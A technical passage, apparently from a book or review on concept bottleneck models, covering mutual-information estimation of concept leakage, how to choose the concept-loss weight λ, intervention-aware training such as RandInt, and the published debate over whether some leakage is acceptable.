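### Estimating mutual information from samples

The hand calculation was exact because the predictions took only three values and their probabilities were known. Real predictions are continuous, and a developer has a limited number of images.

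The simplest approach sorts the predictions into bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each label. This finds information even where there is none. For *B* bins, *L* labels and *N* images, a prediction unrelated to the label appears to carry roughly

$$\frac{(B-1)(L-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With ten bins, 200 species and 5,000 images, this bias is about 0.26 bits. A yes-or-no concept that is equally unrelated to the label has only two values, so it appears to carry about 0.03 bits. The difference would look like leakage and give a label score of 0.03. A developer can measure the bias by shuffling the labels at random and repeating the calculation, since any information that remains is an artifact.

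Parisini and colleagues instead use the KSG estimator, which is based on the distances between each example and its three nearest neighbors. It needs no bins, but its bias depends on the number of dimensions, so scores for models that represent concepts with vectors are not directly comparable with scores for models that use single numbers.

If a network gives every photograph a slightly different output, that output could in theory identify the photograph and hence its label, so the true mutual information would be as large as possible. Differences too fine for an estimator's bins or neighborhoods don't affect its estimate, so the result depends partly on those settings. Comparisons between training regimes are meaningful only with the same estimator, settings and number of images.

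The label score also depends on the number of labels, because it divides by *H*(*y*). Half a bit of extra information gives a score of 0.25 with four equally common species but 0.07 with 200, so no single threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable leakage across datasets. A better reference is the score of an independently trained model on the same data, computed with hard concepts as well as soft ones. That model's concept predictor receives no task gradient, so the amount by which a joint model's score exceeds the reference estimates the leakage added by the task loss.

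## Choosing the weight of the concept loss

In joint training, the concept-loss weight λ is the most direct control over how far the task loss can distort the concepts. Researchers often copy its value from earlier papers, but the same value can have very different effects in different models.

### The two ends of the scale

Joint training minimizes $L_Y+\lambda L_C$. At λ = 0 the concept loss has no effect, and the result is the unconstrained model. In theory, even a tiny positive λ favors the network whose outputs best match the concepts among those that predict the label equally well. If the concepts determine the label, a perfectly trained network could therefore predict both, however small λ is.

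In practice, training can stop far short of that. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained joint models with three values of λ on pictures of colored shapes, using ten yes-or-no concepts and five classes. The table gives averages over five runs.

| λ | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
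| 0.01 | 99.6% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

The results for λ = 1 show that this network can predict both the labels and the concepts almost perfectly. The models with smaller λ probably learned some other code for the labels early in training, and the concept gradient was then too weak to replace it. This problem is not visible in the task accuracy.

At the other end of the scale, it helps to divide the objective by λ, which doesn't change where its minimum lies:

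$$L_C+\frac{1}{\lambda}L_Y$$

As λ grows, the task loss has less influence on the concept predictor, which in the limit fits only the concepts. The head has no effect on $L_C$, so it still minimizes the task loss for whatever predictions it receives. Joint training therefore becomes nearly the same as sequential training, except that the task loss still determines which concept predictor is learned when several fit the training annotations equally well, as can happen when a network is large enough to memorize the annotations.

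In practice, the match with sequential training also depends on the optimizer. With step size η, plain gradient descent updates the concept predictor's parameters θ and the head's parameters φ by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(\lambda\nabla_\theta L_C+\nabla_\theta L_Y),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi L_Y$$

The concept loss therefore acts with a step size of ηλ. Suppose training becomes unstable when this product exceeds 0.01. With λ = 100, η can't be larger than 0.0001. The head is trained with the same small η, so it may still be badly undertrained when training ends. Sequential training avoids this because the head has its own step size. Joint training can also use a separate step size for the head. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez set the head's learning rate ten times higher than the concept predictor's.

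The Adam optimizer largely avoids the problem. It divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant barely changes the update. Koh and colleagues used Adam for the knee models and gradient descent with momentum for the bird models. For birds, changing λ therefore changed both the step size and the balance between the losses.

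The length of training matters too. For the knee models, Koh and colleagues kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest grade error on validation data, so the grades influence the concept predictor through the choice of epoch, however large λ is.

### Why the same λ can mean different things

Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, which looks like a hundredfold difference. But their objective adds up the losses of all *k* concepts, so

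$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{C_j}=\lambda k\cdot\overline{L_C}$$

where $\overline{L_C}$ is the mean loss per concept. The weight on that mean is 1 × 10 = 10 for knees and 0.01 × 112 = 1.12 for birds, only about nine times smaller.

Many software libraries average the concept loss by default. Someone who copies λ = 0.01 from the bird experiment into such code gives the mean concept loss a weight of 0.01 instead of 1.12, which is 112 times too small. Checking the code as well as the formula before reusing a value avoids this error. Some code also divides the whole objective by a constant such as 1 + λ*k*. This changes the step size under gradient descent but not the balance between the losses.

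The types of loss also affect the relative size of the two terms. At the start of training, a bird model that gives every species the same probability has a task loss of ln 200 ≈ 5.3. If it also gives every concept a probability of 0.5, its weighted concept loss is 1.12 × ln 2 ≈ 0.8, so the task loss is nearly seven times as large.

The knee models use squared error, and Koh and colleagues rescaled each finding to a variance of 1. Predicting the average for everything therefore gives a weighted concept loss of 10 and a task loss of at most 2.25, the largest possible variance on a scale from 0 to 3, so the concept term is at least four times as large as the task loss. It is still larger after training, when the joint model's test errors correspond to a weighted concept loss of about 2.9 and a task loss of about 0.17. The size of a loss is only a rough guide to the size of its gradient, but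 these figures suggest that the two models balance their losses very differently.

The bird models also use class-imbalance weights, which multiply λ. If there are nine absent concepts for each present one and the average weight is 1, a present concept has a weight of 5 and an absent one 0.56. With λ = 0.01, their effective weights are 0.05 and 0.0056.

Even a correctly converted λ may not suit a different number of concepts. Suppose that the head gives each of *k* concepts the same weight *w*, and that a hidden shift of *s* in the label score would improve the task loss. The model can move every concept logit by *s*/(*wk*). Using the earlier formula for small shifts, the total cost in concept loss is about

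$$\lambda k\cdot\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{s}{wk}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda\,p(1-p)\,s^2}{2w^2k}$$

Doubling the number of concepts halves the penalty for hiding the same information if the concept loss is summed, and cuts it to a quarter if the loss is averaged. This assumes the network can make all these small shifts, but the smaller penalty is a good reason to repeat the search for λ after adding many concepts.

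### Values in published work

The table lists values of λ from several papers. Where it is unclear whether the researchers averaged or summed the concept loss, the fourth column gives the weight on the mean loss for both cases, with the averaged case first.

| Model and data | Concepts | λ | Weight on the mean concept loss | How the researchers chose λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, knees | 10 | 1 | 10 | Highest task accuracy with high concept accuracy |
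| Koh and colleagues, birds | 112 | 0.01 | 1.12 | Highest task accuracy with high concept accuracy |
| Shin and colleagues, birds | 112 | 0.01 | 0.01 or 1.12 | Copied from Koh and colleagues |
| Shin and colleagues, skin disease | 22 | 0.01 to 5 | 0.01 to 5, or 0.22 to 110 | Tried four values, none of which made corrections useful |
| Shin and colleagues, synthetic data | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 or 10 | Searched over 0.01, 0.1 and 1 |
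| Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, birds | 112 | 1 | 1 or 112 | Fixed at 1 |
| Parisini and colleagues, TabularToy | 3 | 0.01 to 10 | 0.01 to 10, or 0.03 to 30 | Compared six values |
| Parisini and colleagues, dSprites | 5 | 0.01 to 10 | 0.01 to 10, or 0.05 to 50 | Compared six values |
| Parisini and colleagues, 3dshapes | 6 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.001 to 1, or 0.006 to 6 | Compared seven values |

In the bird model with λ = 1, the concept loss might have a hundred times the weight it has in the 2020 model if the code sums the losses for individual concepts, or almost exactly the same weight if it averages them.

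Some published weights are far larger. *SL-CBM* (2026), whose model ties concepts to regions of the image, gives its concept loss a weight of 10,000 and its task loss a weight of 1, following the settings of an earlier model. This doesn't necessarily mean it enforces concepts more strictly than the others, because the effect of a weight also depends on the size of the loss it multiplies.

A paper that reports λ should therefore also give the number of concepts, the type of each loss, any class weights, and whether the code sums or averages.

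### How leakage changes with λ

Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in joint models with low, intermediate and high values of λ. Their scores measure extra information about the label and about other concepts. They trained some models whose heads take probabilities and others whose heads take logits.

Leakage fell as λ rose but leveled off above zero. On each dataset, the lowest level was higher with logits than with probabilities, and raising λ reduced leakage less with logits. At low λ, both kinds of model leaked heavily and to a similar degree.

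Leakage may have a floor because a joint model with a large λ approaches a sequential one, whose predictions already contain extra information about the input. If so, increasing λ further can't bring leakage below the level of a sequential model with the same type of concepts. Using hard concepts can bring it lower. The hard, independently trained models in these experiments had leakage scores close to zero.

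Very large weights caused new problems. On TabularToy, task accuracy exceeded 90% in only three of five training runs at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in the models with probabilities rose again at high λ, to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues conclude that each class of model has its own range of suitable weights, with more leakage below it and frequent training failures above it. They put the upper end at roughly 10, but that figure depends on their losses and datasets.

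They attribute the failures to too much emphasis on learning the concepts. However, the limit doesn't predict a failed run, since a hard model reached 99.0% on the same TabularToy data. The head's small step size isn't an obvious cause either, because they used Adam. Whatever the cause, a model with a large λ that performs much worse than a sequential one has probably trained badly, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts.

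A larger λ also doesn't fix an incomplete concept set or a head that is too simple. With about a third of the concepts missing, the label score at high λ was similar to that of models with complete sets, but the predicted concepts still carried more information about each other. Task accuracy also fell at high λ, while at low λ it was roughly as high as with the complete set because leakage made up for the missing concepts.

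Parisini and colleagues also compared the joint models, which used concept probabilities, at high λ (10 for TabularToy and dSprites, 1 for 3dshapes) with hard, independently trained models.

| Task accuracy | Joint, high λ | Hard, independent |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| dSprites | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| 3dshapes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TabularToy, head too simple | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| dSprites, head too simple | 0.983 | 0.928 |
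| 3dshapes, head too simple | 0.998 | 0.854 |

Joint training has a clear advantage only when the head is too simple to represent the label rule. On 3dshapes, joint training reaches an accuracy of 0.998, while a linear head given the true concepts reaches only 0.859, so the difference must come from leakage.

In concept embedding models, by contrast, increasing λ does not reliably reduce leakage. The concept loss acts on a probability computed from each concept's vectors, while the head receives the vectors themselves. Raising λ removed extra information from the probabilities, but the vectors came to carry more information about other concepts.

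### How the usual selection rule can fail

Koh and colleagues' rule works well on the colored shapes, where it rejects λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 because concept accuracy is near chance. It fails when leakage doesn't lower concept accuracy, as in the three pairs of models that Parisini and colleagues matched on accuracy. The table lists these models' settings and accuracies alongside the intervention scores given earlier; an intervention score of zero is best.

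| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

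On TabularToy, the rule would select the worse model, because that model scores slightly higher on both accuracies. On 3dshapes, the rule wouldn't distinguish between the two models, even though one handles corrections perfectly and the other fails badly.

An incomplete concept set makes the bias stronger, because leakage then raises task accuracy. In the clothing experiment by Kalampalikis and colleagues, the joint model had a concept accuracy of 96.7%, yet its task accuracy was 31 points above the limit set by its concepts. Unless "high concept accuracy" means more than 96.7%, the rule would lead to choosing this model over one that stays within the limit.

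λ may matter even when it hardly affects accuracy. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which studies training across several institutions, reports almost constant task and concept accuracy over a range of weights on two datasets, ASIA and ALARM. On chest x-rays from SIIM-Pneumothorax, a larger weight raised concept accuracy slightly. But the 3dshapes models also had identical accuracies, and they responded to corrections in completely different ways.

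### A procedure for choosing λ

A better search also measures leakage and the response to corrections:

1. Average the concept loss over concepts, so that λ is the weight on the mean. Record any class weights.
2. Train a head on true concepts to find the ceiling, and train a sequential model as a reference for large λ.
3. Train joint models with λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, using at least three random seeds for each. If the optimizer is plain gradient descent or uses momentum, tune the learning rate again for each λ.
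4. On validation data, record task accuracy, concept accuracy, task accuracy with every concept corrected, and a leakage score.
5. Discard values where task accuracy is clearly below the sequential model's or varies wildly between seeds.
6. Add two or three values of λ around the best candidates, and choose according to how people will use the model.

The weights are spaced by factors of ten because the useful range can span several orders of magnitude. A search over 0.8, 1 and 1.2 would mostly measure random variation.

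Here is an invented example with a true-concept ceiling of 90%.

| λ on the mean loss | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, all concepts corrected | Label leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 93% | 41% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 83% | 96% | 70% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 80% | 97% | 87% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 79% | 97% | 88% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 97% | 66% | 0.06 |
| Sequential reference | 79% | 97% | 88% | 0.04 |

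If "high" concept accuracy means at least 95%, the 2020 rule gives λ = 1. For a radiologist who will correct findings, λ = 10 is better. Its accuracy is three points lower before correction but 17 points higher when she corrects every finding. If she will usually correct only two findings, the developer should also compare accuracy after two corrections, since a model that is accurate after full correction can still be inaccurate after partial correction.

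When people will read the concepts without correcting them, leakage matters more than corrected accuracy. A sensible choice is the smallest λ whose leakage score is about as low as the scores at larger values, which is again 10. If nobody will read or correct the concepts, the developer should choose by task accuracy alone and also compare an unconstrained model and a multi-task model. The run with λ = 1,000 is a training failure, because it scores 18 points below the sequential model it should resemble.

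The search for a weight needs validation images that are kept separate from the training data. For birds, Koh and colleagues retrained on both sets after the search. This gives the final model more data but leaves only the test set for checking whether leakage has changed, so it helps to set aside a few hundred images before retraining.

Testing five values of λ with three seeds each takes 15 training runs. To reduce the computation, *SL-CBM* tunes the loss weights on a small dataset and then applies them to the full one. This worked in its experiment, but overfitting can change with the amount of data, so it's safer to also train the full model with a neighboring value of λ.

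### Alternatives to a fixed weight

The automatic scaling in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* removes part of the problem. Because the method multiplies λ by the ratio of the average task loss to the average concept loss, the weighted concept loss is approximately

$$\tilde\lambda L_C\approx\lambda\,\overline{L_Y}$$

so λ sets its size relative to the task loss. Summing 112 concept losses instead of averaging them makes the concept loss 112 times larger and the effective weight 112 times smaller, so the result is the same. With the default λ = 1, the two terms have about the same size. In the 2020 knee model, by comparison, the weighted concept loss ended up roughly 17 times as large as the task loss on test images.

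A drawback of the scaling is that the effective weight of the concept loss shrinks along with the task loss late in training. With a fixed λ, the concept loss dominates once the task loss is close to zero, so training can undo distortions.

The paper gives no direct evidence that the scaling improves a model, because its ablation study varies the type of head and the leakage penalty but not the scaling. On news articles, the penalty lowered the label leakage score from 0.279 to 0.075, while task accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97% and concept error stayed about the same. Penalizing leakage directly may therefore reduce accuracy less than raising λ does, though the ablation doesn't compare the two.

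Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez instead change the task loss by training one concept predictor with five heads and averaging the heads' task losses. Each head receives the concepts with a random 20% set to zero, which keeps the heads from becoming identical. A code that helps only one head then gets less reinforcement. On the colored shapes with λ = 0.1, the method raised task accuracy with true concepts from 33.8% to 48.2%. Increasing λ to 1 instead raised it to 100%, so a developer should try a larger weight first.

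Multi-task learning offers other automatic methods. Some learn the loss weights during training from the estimated noise in each task. Others detect when two gradients conflict and remove the part of one that opposes the other. Applied to the task gradient in a joint model, this correction would keep it from directly opposing the concept gradient. It wouldn't necessarily prevent leakage, since small shifts in a concept prediction can carry label information while barely raising the concept loss. Models trained with these methods would need the same checks as any other.

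### Noisy concept labels

A large λ makes the model follow the annotations closely. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez warn that this may carry annotation errors into the bottleneck, especially when a language model supplied the labels. They don't vary the amount of label noise in their experiments, so they don't measure this effect.

The likely harm from annotation errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose annotators mislabel a clearly visible concept at random 20% of the time. When the concept is present, the concept loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.8 instead of 1, which is too low but still above 0.5. But if annotators miss a certain kind of faint bone spur 60% of the time, the loss for those spurs is lowest at 0.4, and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to that wrong value.

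The task loss can help here if the task labels are more reliable than the concept labels, as is probably true of the knee grades, which were read twice. The grade could then push a wrongly low bone-spur prediction upward. The same push can make the bone-spur output encode the grade, and ordinary validation data can't distinguish the two effects. If the annotators also missed faint spurs in the validation data, a model that correctly detects one is marked wrong, which lowers its measured concept accuracy and biases the search toward a larger λ.

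To check for this, a developer can ask an expert to relabel a few hundred validation images without seeing the grades or the original annotations, and measure each model's concept accuracy against the new labels. If a model trained with a smaller λ is more accurate on the new labels, errors in the original annotations are probably reducing concept accuracy. Correcting the faulty labels is then safer than lowering λ for every concept, which would also allow more leakage in the concepts that the annotators labeled well.

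## Adding corrected concepts to joint training

In ordinary joint training, the head receives only predicted concepts. When a radiologist later replaces a predicted finding with the true one, the head receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Developers can prepare the head for these corrections by mixing true concepts into joint training, which produces a range of methods between joint and independent training.

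### Replacing predictions at random

RandInt, short for random intervention, overwrites some of the predictions during training. For each image and each concept, a random draw decides whether the head receives the prediction or the true value:

$$\tilde c_j=m_j\,c_j+(1-m_j)\,\hat c_j,\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{with probability } p\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The task loss uses *f*(*c̃*), and the concept loss stays the same. In a model with one number per concept, replacing a predicted concept blocks the task gradient through it, because the prediction no longer affects the predicted label. Setting *p* = 0 gives joint training. With *p* = 1, the head receives only true concepts and the task gradient never reaches the concept predictor, so the two parts train independently.

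Researchers have mostly used RandInt with models that represent concepts as vectors. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" ($v^+$) and one for "absent" ($v^-$), and gives the head a mixture weighted by the predicted probability:

$$w_j=\hat c_j\,v_j^{+}+(1-\hat c_j)\,v_j^{-}$$

A correction sets the probability to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors come from the image, so the selected one can still carry other information about the image. Espinosa Zarlenga trained these models with *p* = 0.25, and a related design with *p* = 0.5. On the bird task with only 22 of the 112 concepts, correcting concepts made concept embedding models more accurate only if he had trained them with RandInt.

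The head rarely trains on heavily corrected inputs when *p* is small. With 22 concepts and *p* = 0.25, five or six concepts per image are corrected on average, and more than half are corrected in only about 0.3% of cases.

RandInt can also have a side effect that Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. The predictor can lower the task loss by putting more label information into the vector that matches the true concept, since a correction selects that vector. They found this leakage on one of their three synthetic datasets, where it was stronger with a larger *p* and a larger concept-loss weight.

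### A loss for fully corrected concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's alternative computes the task loss twice for each image, once with the predicted concepts and once with all of them replaced by their true values. For a model with one number per concept, the objective is

$$L=L_Y\big(f(\hat c),y\big)+\lambda L_C(\hat c,c)+\lambda_{\text{int}}\,L_{\text{int}},\qquad L_{\text{int}}=L_Y\big(f(c),y\big)$$

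The extra term needs only one more pass through the head. Adding it to a concept embedding model increased training time by about 10%. If the head takes logits, the developer has to choose logits to represent the true values. Espinosa Zarlenga used 5 for "present" and −5 for "absent". The head trains on these logits, so it can learn what they mean before anyone uses them for a correction.

Dividing the objective by $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ shows what happens when this weight is very large:

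$$L_{\text{int}}+\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{int}}}\big(L_Y(f(\hat c),y)+\lambda L_C(\hat c,c)\big)$$

As $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ grows, the second part stops influencing the head, which then minimizes the task loss on true concepts, as in independent training. However, the concept predictor does not affect $L_{\text{int}}$ in this kind of model, so it still minimizes $L_Y(f(\hat c),y)+\lambda L_C$, and the task loss can still distort its predictions to suit the head. In the limit, only the head is trained as in independent training, whereas RandInt with *p* = 1 trains both the head and the concept predictor that way.

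The made-up example of the tilted x-rays, where only the narrowing on the inner side determines the grade, shows what happens in between. The table gives the mean squared error of a linear head fitted to a frozen predictor, for different weights on the extra term.

| $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ | No corrections | Inner side corrected | Outer side corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sequential head) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
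| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Infinite (independent head) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A weight of 1 halves the error after both corrections and adds only about 0.01 to the error without corrections. But correcting the outer side alone still makes the predicted grade less accurate at every finite weight in the table. The extra term trains the head on fully correct concepts, not on a mixture of true and predicted values.

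### Birds with 22 concepts

The extra term is most useful when the concept set is incomplete and the model has another way to pass information to the head. Espinosa Zarlenga used it to train the hybrid bird model described earlier, which has 22 concept predictions and 500 unnamed units. A correction overwrites one of the concept predictions and leaves the 500 units unchanged, so the full-replacement loss becomes $L_Y(f(c,r(x)),y)$, where *r*(*x*) represents those units. He tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10 and chose 5, which gave the largest area under the intervention curve on validation data.

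| | Hybrid model with $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ = 5 | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy without corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Correcting the hybrid model's concepts improved it only when it was trained with the extra term. With the term, correcting concepts also improved joint models with logits and concept embedding models trained without RandInt.

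Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the hybrid head uses the concepts the way an independent head does. Both heads are linear, so he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid head's top five were also in the independent head's top five. Two independent heads trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, which is not significantly more. A hybrid head trained without the extra term shared only 2.01. Picking five of the hybrid head's 522 inputs at random would give an overlap of about 0.05.

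However, this comparison ignores the combined effect of many small weights. Suppose the top five weights are all 1 and belong to yes-or-no concepts, while each of the 500 extra units has a weight of 0.1. If all the inputs vary independently and the extra units have a variance of 1, the five concepts contribute at most 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 to the variance of the species score, and the extra units contribute 500 × 0.01 = 5. The two heads could then agree on all five top concepts even though most of the variance in the hybrid model's score came from the unnamed extra units. The two models predict the concepts about equally well, so the hybrid model's lead of nearly 26 points must come largely from the extra units.

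The extra term can strongly affect what a network learns. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units of a network with no concept loss and overwrote them with true concept values when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the 22 units came to predict the matching concepts with an average area under the ROC curve of 80.8%. Guessing would give 50%, and the hybrid model, which also had a concept loss, reached 93.7%.

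He found similar trends on four other tasks, with some exceptions for models without extra units. In one task, he kept only 9 of the 85 concepts in a set of animal photographs. A joint model with one probability per concept was more accurate than the independent model before any corrections, but its accuracy fell when he began correcting concepts. Each correction overwrites the number that carried the extra information, and the extra term cannot restore it. On small datasets, extra units can memorize the training images. To limit this on a task with 717 types of scene and about 20 images of each, he randomly switched off 75% of the extra units during training.

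### The argument that some leakage is necessary

These results are part of Espinosa Zarlenga's broader argument that a head cannot be accurate if it uses only an incomplete concept set. He cites studies in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability, and concludes that a practical model needs some way to get the missing information to the head. Leakage is one way to do this, and he calls it benign if it meets two conditions.

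To state them, he splits the representation of each concept *i* into a part $\bar C_i$, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder $R_i$, which it does not change. *R* is all the remainders together, and the subscript −*i* means "all concepts except *i*".

- **Sufficiency:** $I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$. The remainders contain whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts.
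- **Localization:** $I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$. The part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

Suppose "black wings" is an annotated concept and beak length is not. Sufficiency requires the extra units to contain the information beak length provides about the species. Localization fails if the extra units also contain a copy of the wing color. The head could then use that copy, and correcting the "black wings" value would have little effect on the prediction.

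The full-replacement loss encourages sufficiency directly. With cross-entropy as the task loss and a flexible enough head, its lowest possible value is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the remainder are known:

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The model cannot change *H*(*Y* | *C*), so minimizing the loss means maximizing *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*), as sufficiency requires. This derivation assumes that a correction changes only the concept part.

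There is no such derivation for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true wing color is available during the corrected pass, storing a second copy elsewhere is unnecessary. The network trained without a concept loss provides indirect evidence for this, since its overwritten units came to predict the matching concepts.

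He presents the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is accurate and responds well to corrections. A hybrid model without the extra term may satisfy both and still respond badly to them, because the response also depends on what the head has learned.

### The objection that such models hide their reasoning

Parisini and colleagues object that someone reading the concepts cannot see the leaked information that the head relies on. They give an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumor's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far it has spread. The two are correlated, so a model may mix information about stage into its value for grade. Doctors assess grade and stage separately because each guides treatment, and a mixed value could mislead them.

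This objection holds even when intervention curves are good. In concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors for a single yes-or-no concept formed many clusters that followed the task label, regardless of the concept-loss weight or the RandInt probability. Some of these models still had a perfect intervention score. If the "present" and "absent" vectors both encode information about the label, selecting the correct one preserves the leaked information, and accuracy stays high. A linear head does not make the model easier to interpret either, because its weights apply to vector components that have no individual meaning.

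They also warn that a model with unnamed units may rely on those units so heavily that it bypasses the concepts. If the concept set is incomplete, they advise annotating more concepts or, if that is impossible, concluding that the task does not suit a concept-based model given the available data. Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the model and accept that its concepts explain only part of each prediction.

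### Penalizing everything except the concept

The opposite of making room for extra information is to remove it during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with an information bottleneck, a penalty on information that a representation does not need. The usual concept loss requires the representation $z_j$ to contain concept *j* but allows it to contain anything else as well. The penalty targets $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that $z_j$ has about the image beyond the true concept. This quantity is hard to compute, so the method minimizes an upper bound, which reduces to a squared distance:

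$$L=L_Y+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}+\gamma\sum_j (z_j-t_j)^2,\qquad t_j=\begin{cases}3&\text{if concept } j \text{ is present}\\-3&\text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

During training, the method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each $z_j$. The squared distance pulls all images with black wings toward the same value, and the noise hides the small differences that remain. In an ordinary joint model, a large weight in the head can amplify a tiny shift in a logit, but here it would amplify the noise too. A shift of 0.1 up or down carries only about 0.007 bits through this noise.

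Corrections also become simpler, because the head has been trained on inputs of 3 for a present concept and −3 for an absent one.

To test the penalty, the researchers left some label-relevant properties out of the concept sets. They measured how much information the representation contains about those properties beyond what the true concepts provide, as a share of the total uncertainty about those properties. MPI3D and Shapes3D are collections of simple objects with known properties, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

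| Dataset | Omitted information: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Task accuracy: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
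| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the two datasets of simple objects, the strong penalty removed all the measured extra information and most of the accuracy. The concepts in these datasets are weak predictors of the label, and two models that pass hard concepts to the head scored slightly lower, at 24.2% and 29.7% respectively. The ordinary joint model had therefore been getting most of its accuracy from information outside the concepts. The paper argues that such a drop is not a defect, because the remaining accuracy depends less on hidden information.

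The effect was weaker on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed almost none of the measured information, and according to the paper, complete removal is difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy changed little, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB with the strong penalty. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, models trained with a weak or medium penalty responded to corrections better than the alternatives tested. On CUB, the weak penalty did this without reducing accuracy.

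The Shapes3D results also show that a small amount of measured leakage can greatly affect accuracy. With the weak penalty, only 2.5% of the omitted information remained, but accuracy was still 100%, about 70 points higher than with the hard models. This is probably because the measurement tests for the omitted properties, floor and wall color, while the representation may encode the label itself.

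Choosing γ is difficult because, again, nobody outside an experiment knows which properties are missing. The paper suggests using scores that need only the concepts and their representations, including one that measures how well each concept's representation predicts the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues tested that score and found it unreliable. It was well above zero even for hard, independently trained models, and it varied widely when they repeated the calculation on the same model.

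The two sides differ less on design than their arguments suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck* proposes, as future work, adding an extra variable to hold the missing information so that the concept values don't have to. This would be a hybrid model with a penalty on its concept part, and it would also suit Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions.

### What measurements can settle

Experiments can settle some of this dispute. The hybrid model leaks heavily and still improves when someone corrects its concepts, so leakage does not always spoil corrections. Concept embedding models show that a model with a good intervention curve can still contain hidden information.

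Measurements can also show that an explanation is incomplete, for example when a model is more accurate than its true concepts alone would allow. For a hybrid model, a developer can estimate how much the extra units matter by shuffling their values between test images, leaving the concepts in place, and recording how far accuracy falls. If it falls a lot, the listed concepts are a small part of the reason for a typical prediction.

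A leakage score can't show whether a partial explanation is good enough. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested until someone defines the term, and he is right that his hybrid model does better on the usual scores. But those scores measure concept accuracy, corrections and large weights, while the objection is about information the reader can't see. A user study could test the objection directly, for example by measuring whether radiologists catch more of a model's mistakes when its predictions depend only on the listed findings. None of these papers includes such a study.

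### When a correct value makes the prediction worse

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, examined whether his two conditions make corrections safe. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as the change in average task loss:

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing$$

Here $\mathcal R_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in *S*, and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the loss without corrections. A positive value means that the corrections increased the loss.

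They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact. The example in their proof can be restated in terms of knees. Suppose a severity score adds 1 point for a bone spur and 10 points for fluid in the joint. Only spurs are annotated. Spurs and fluid each occur in half of the knees, independently of each other, and the model gets the spur wrong 1% of the time.

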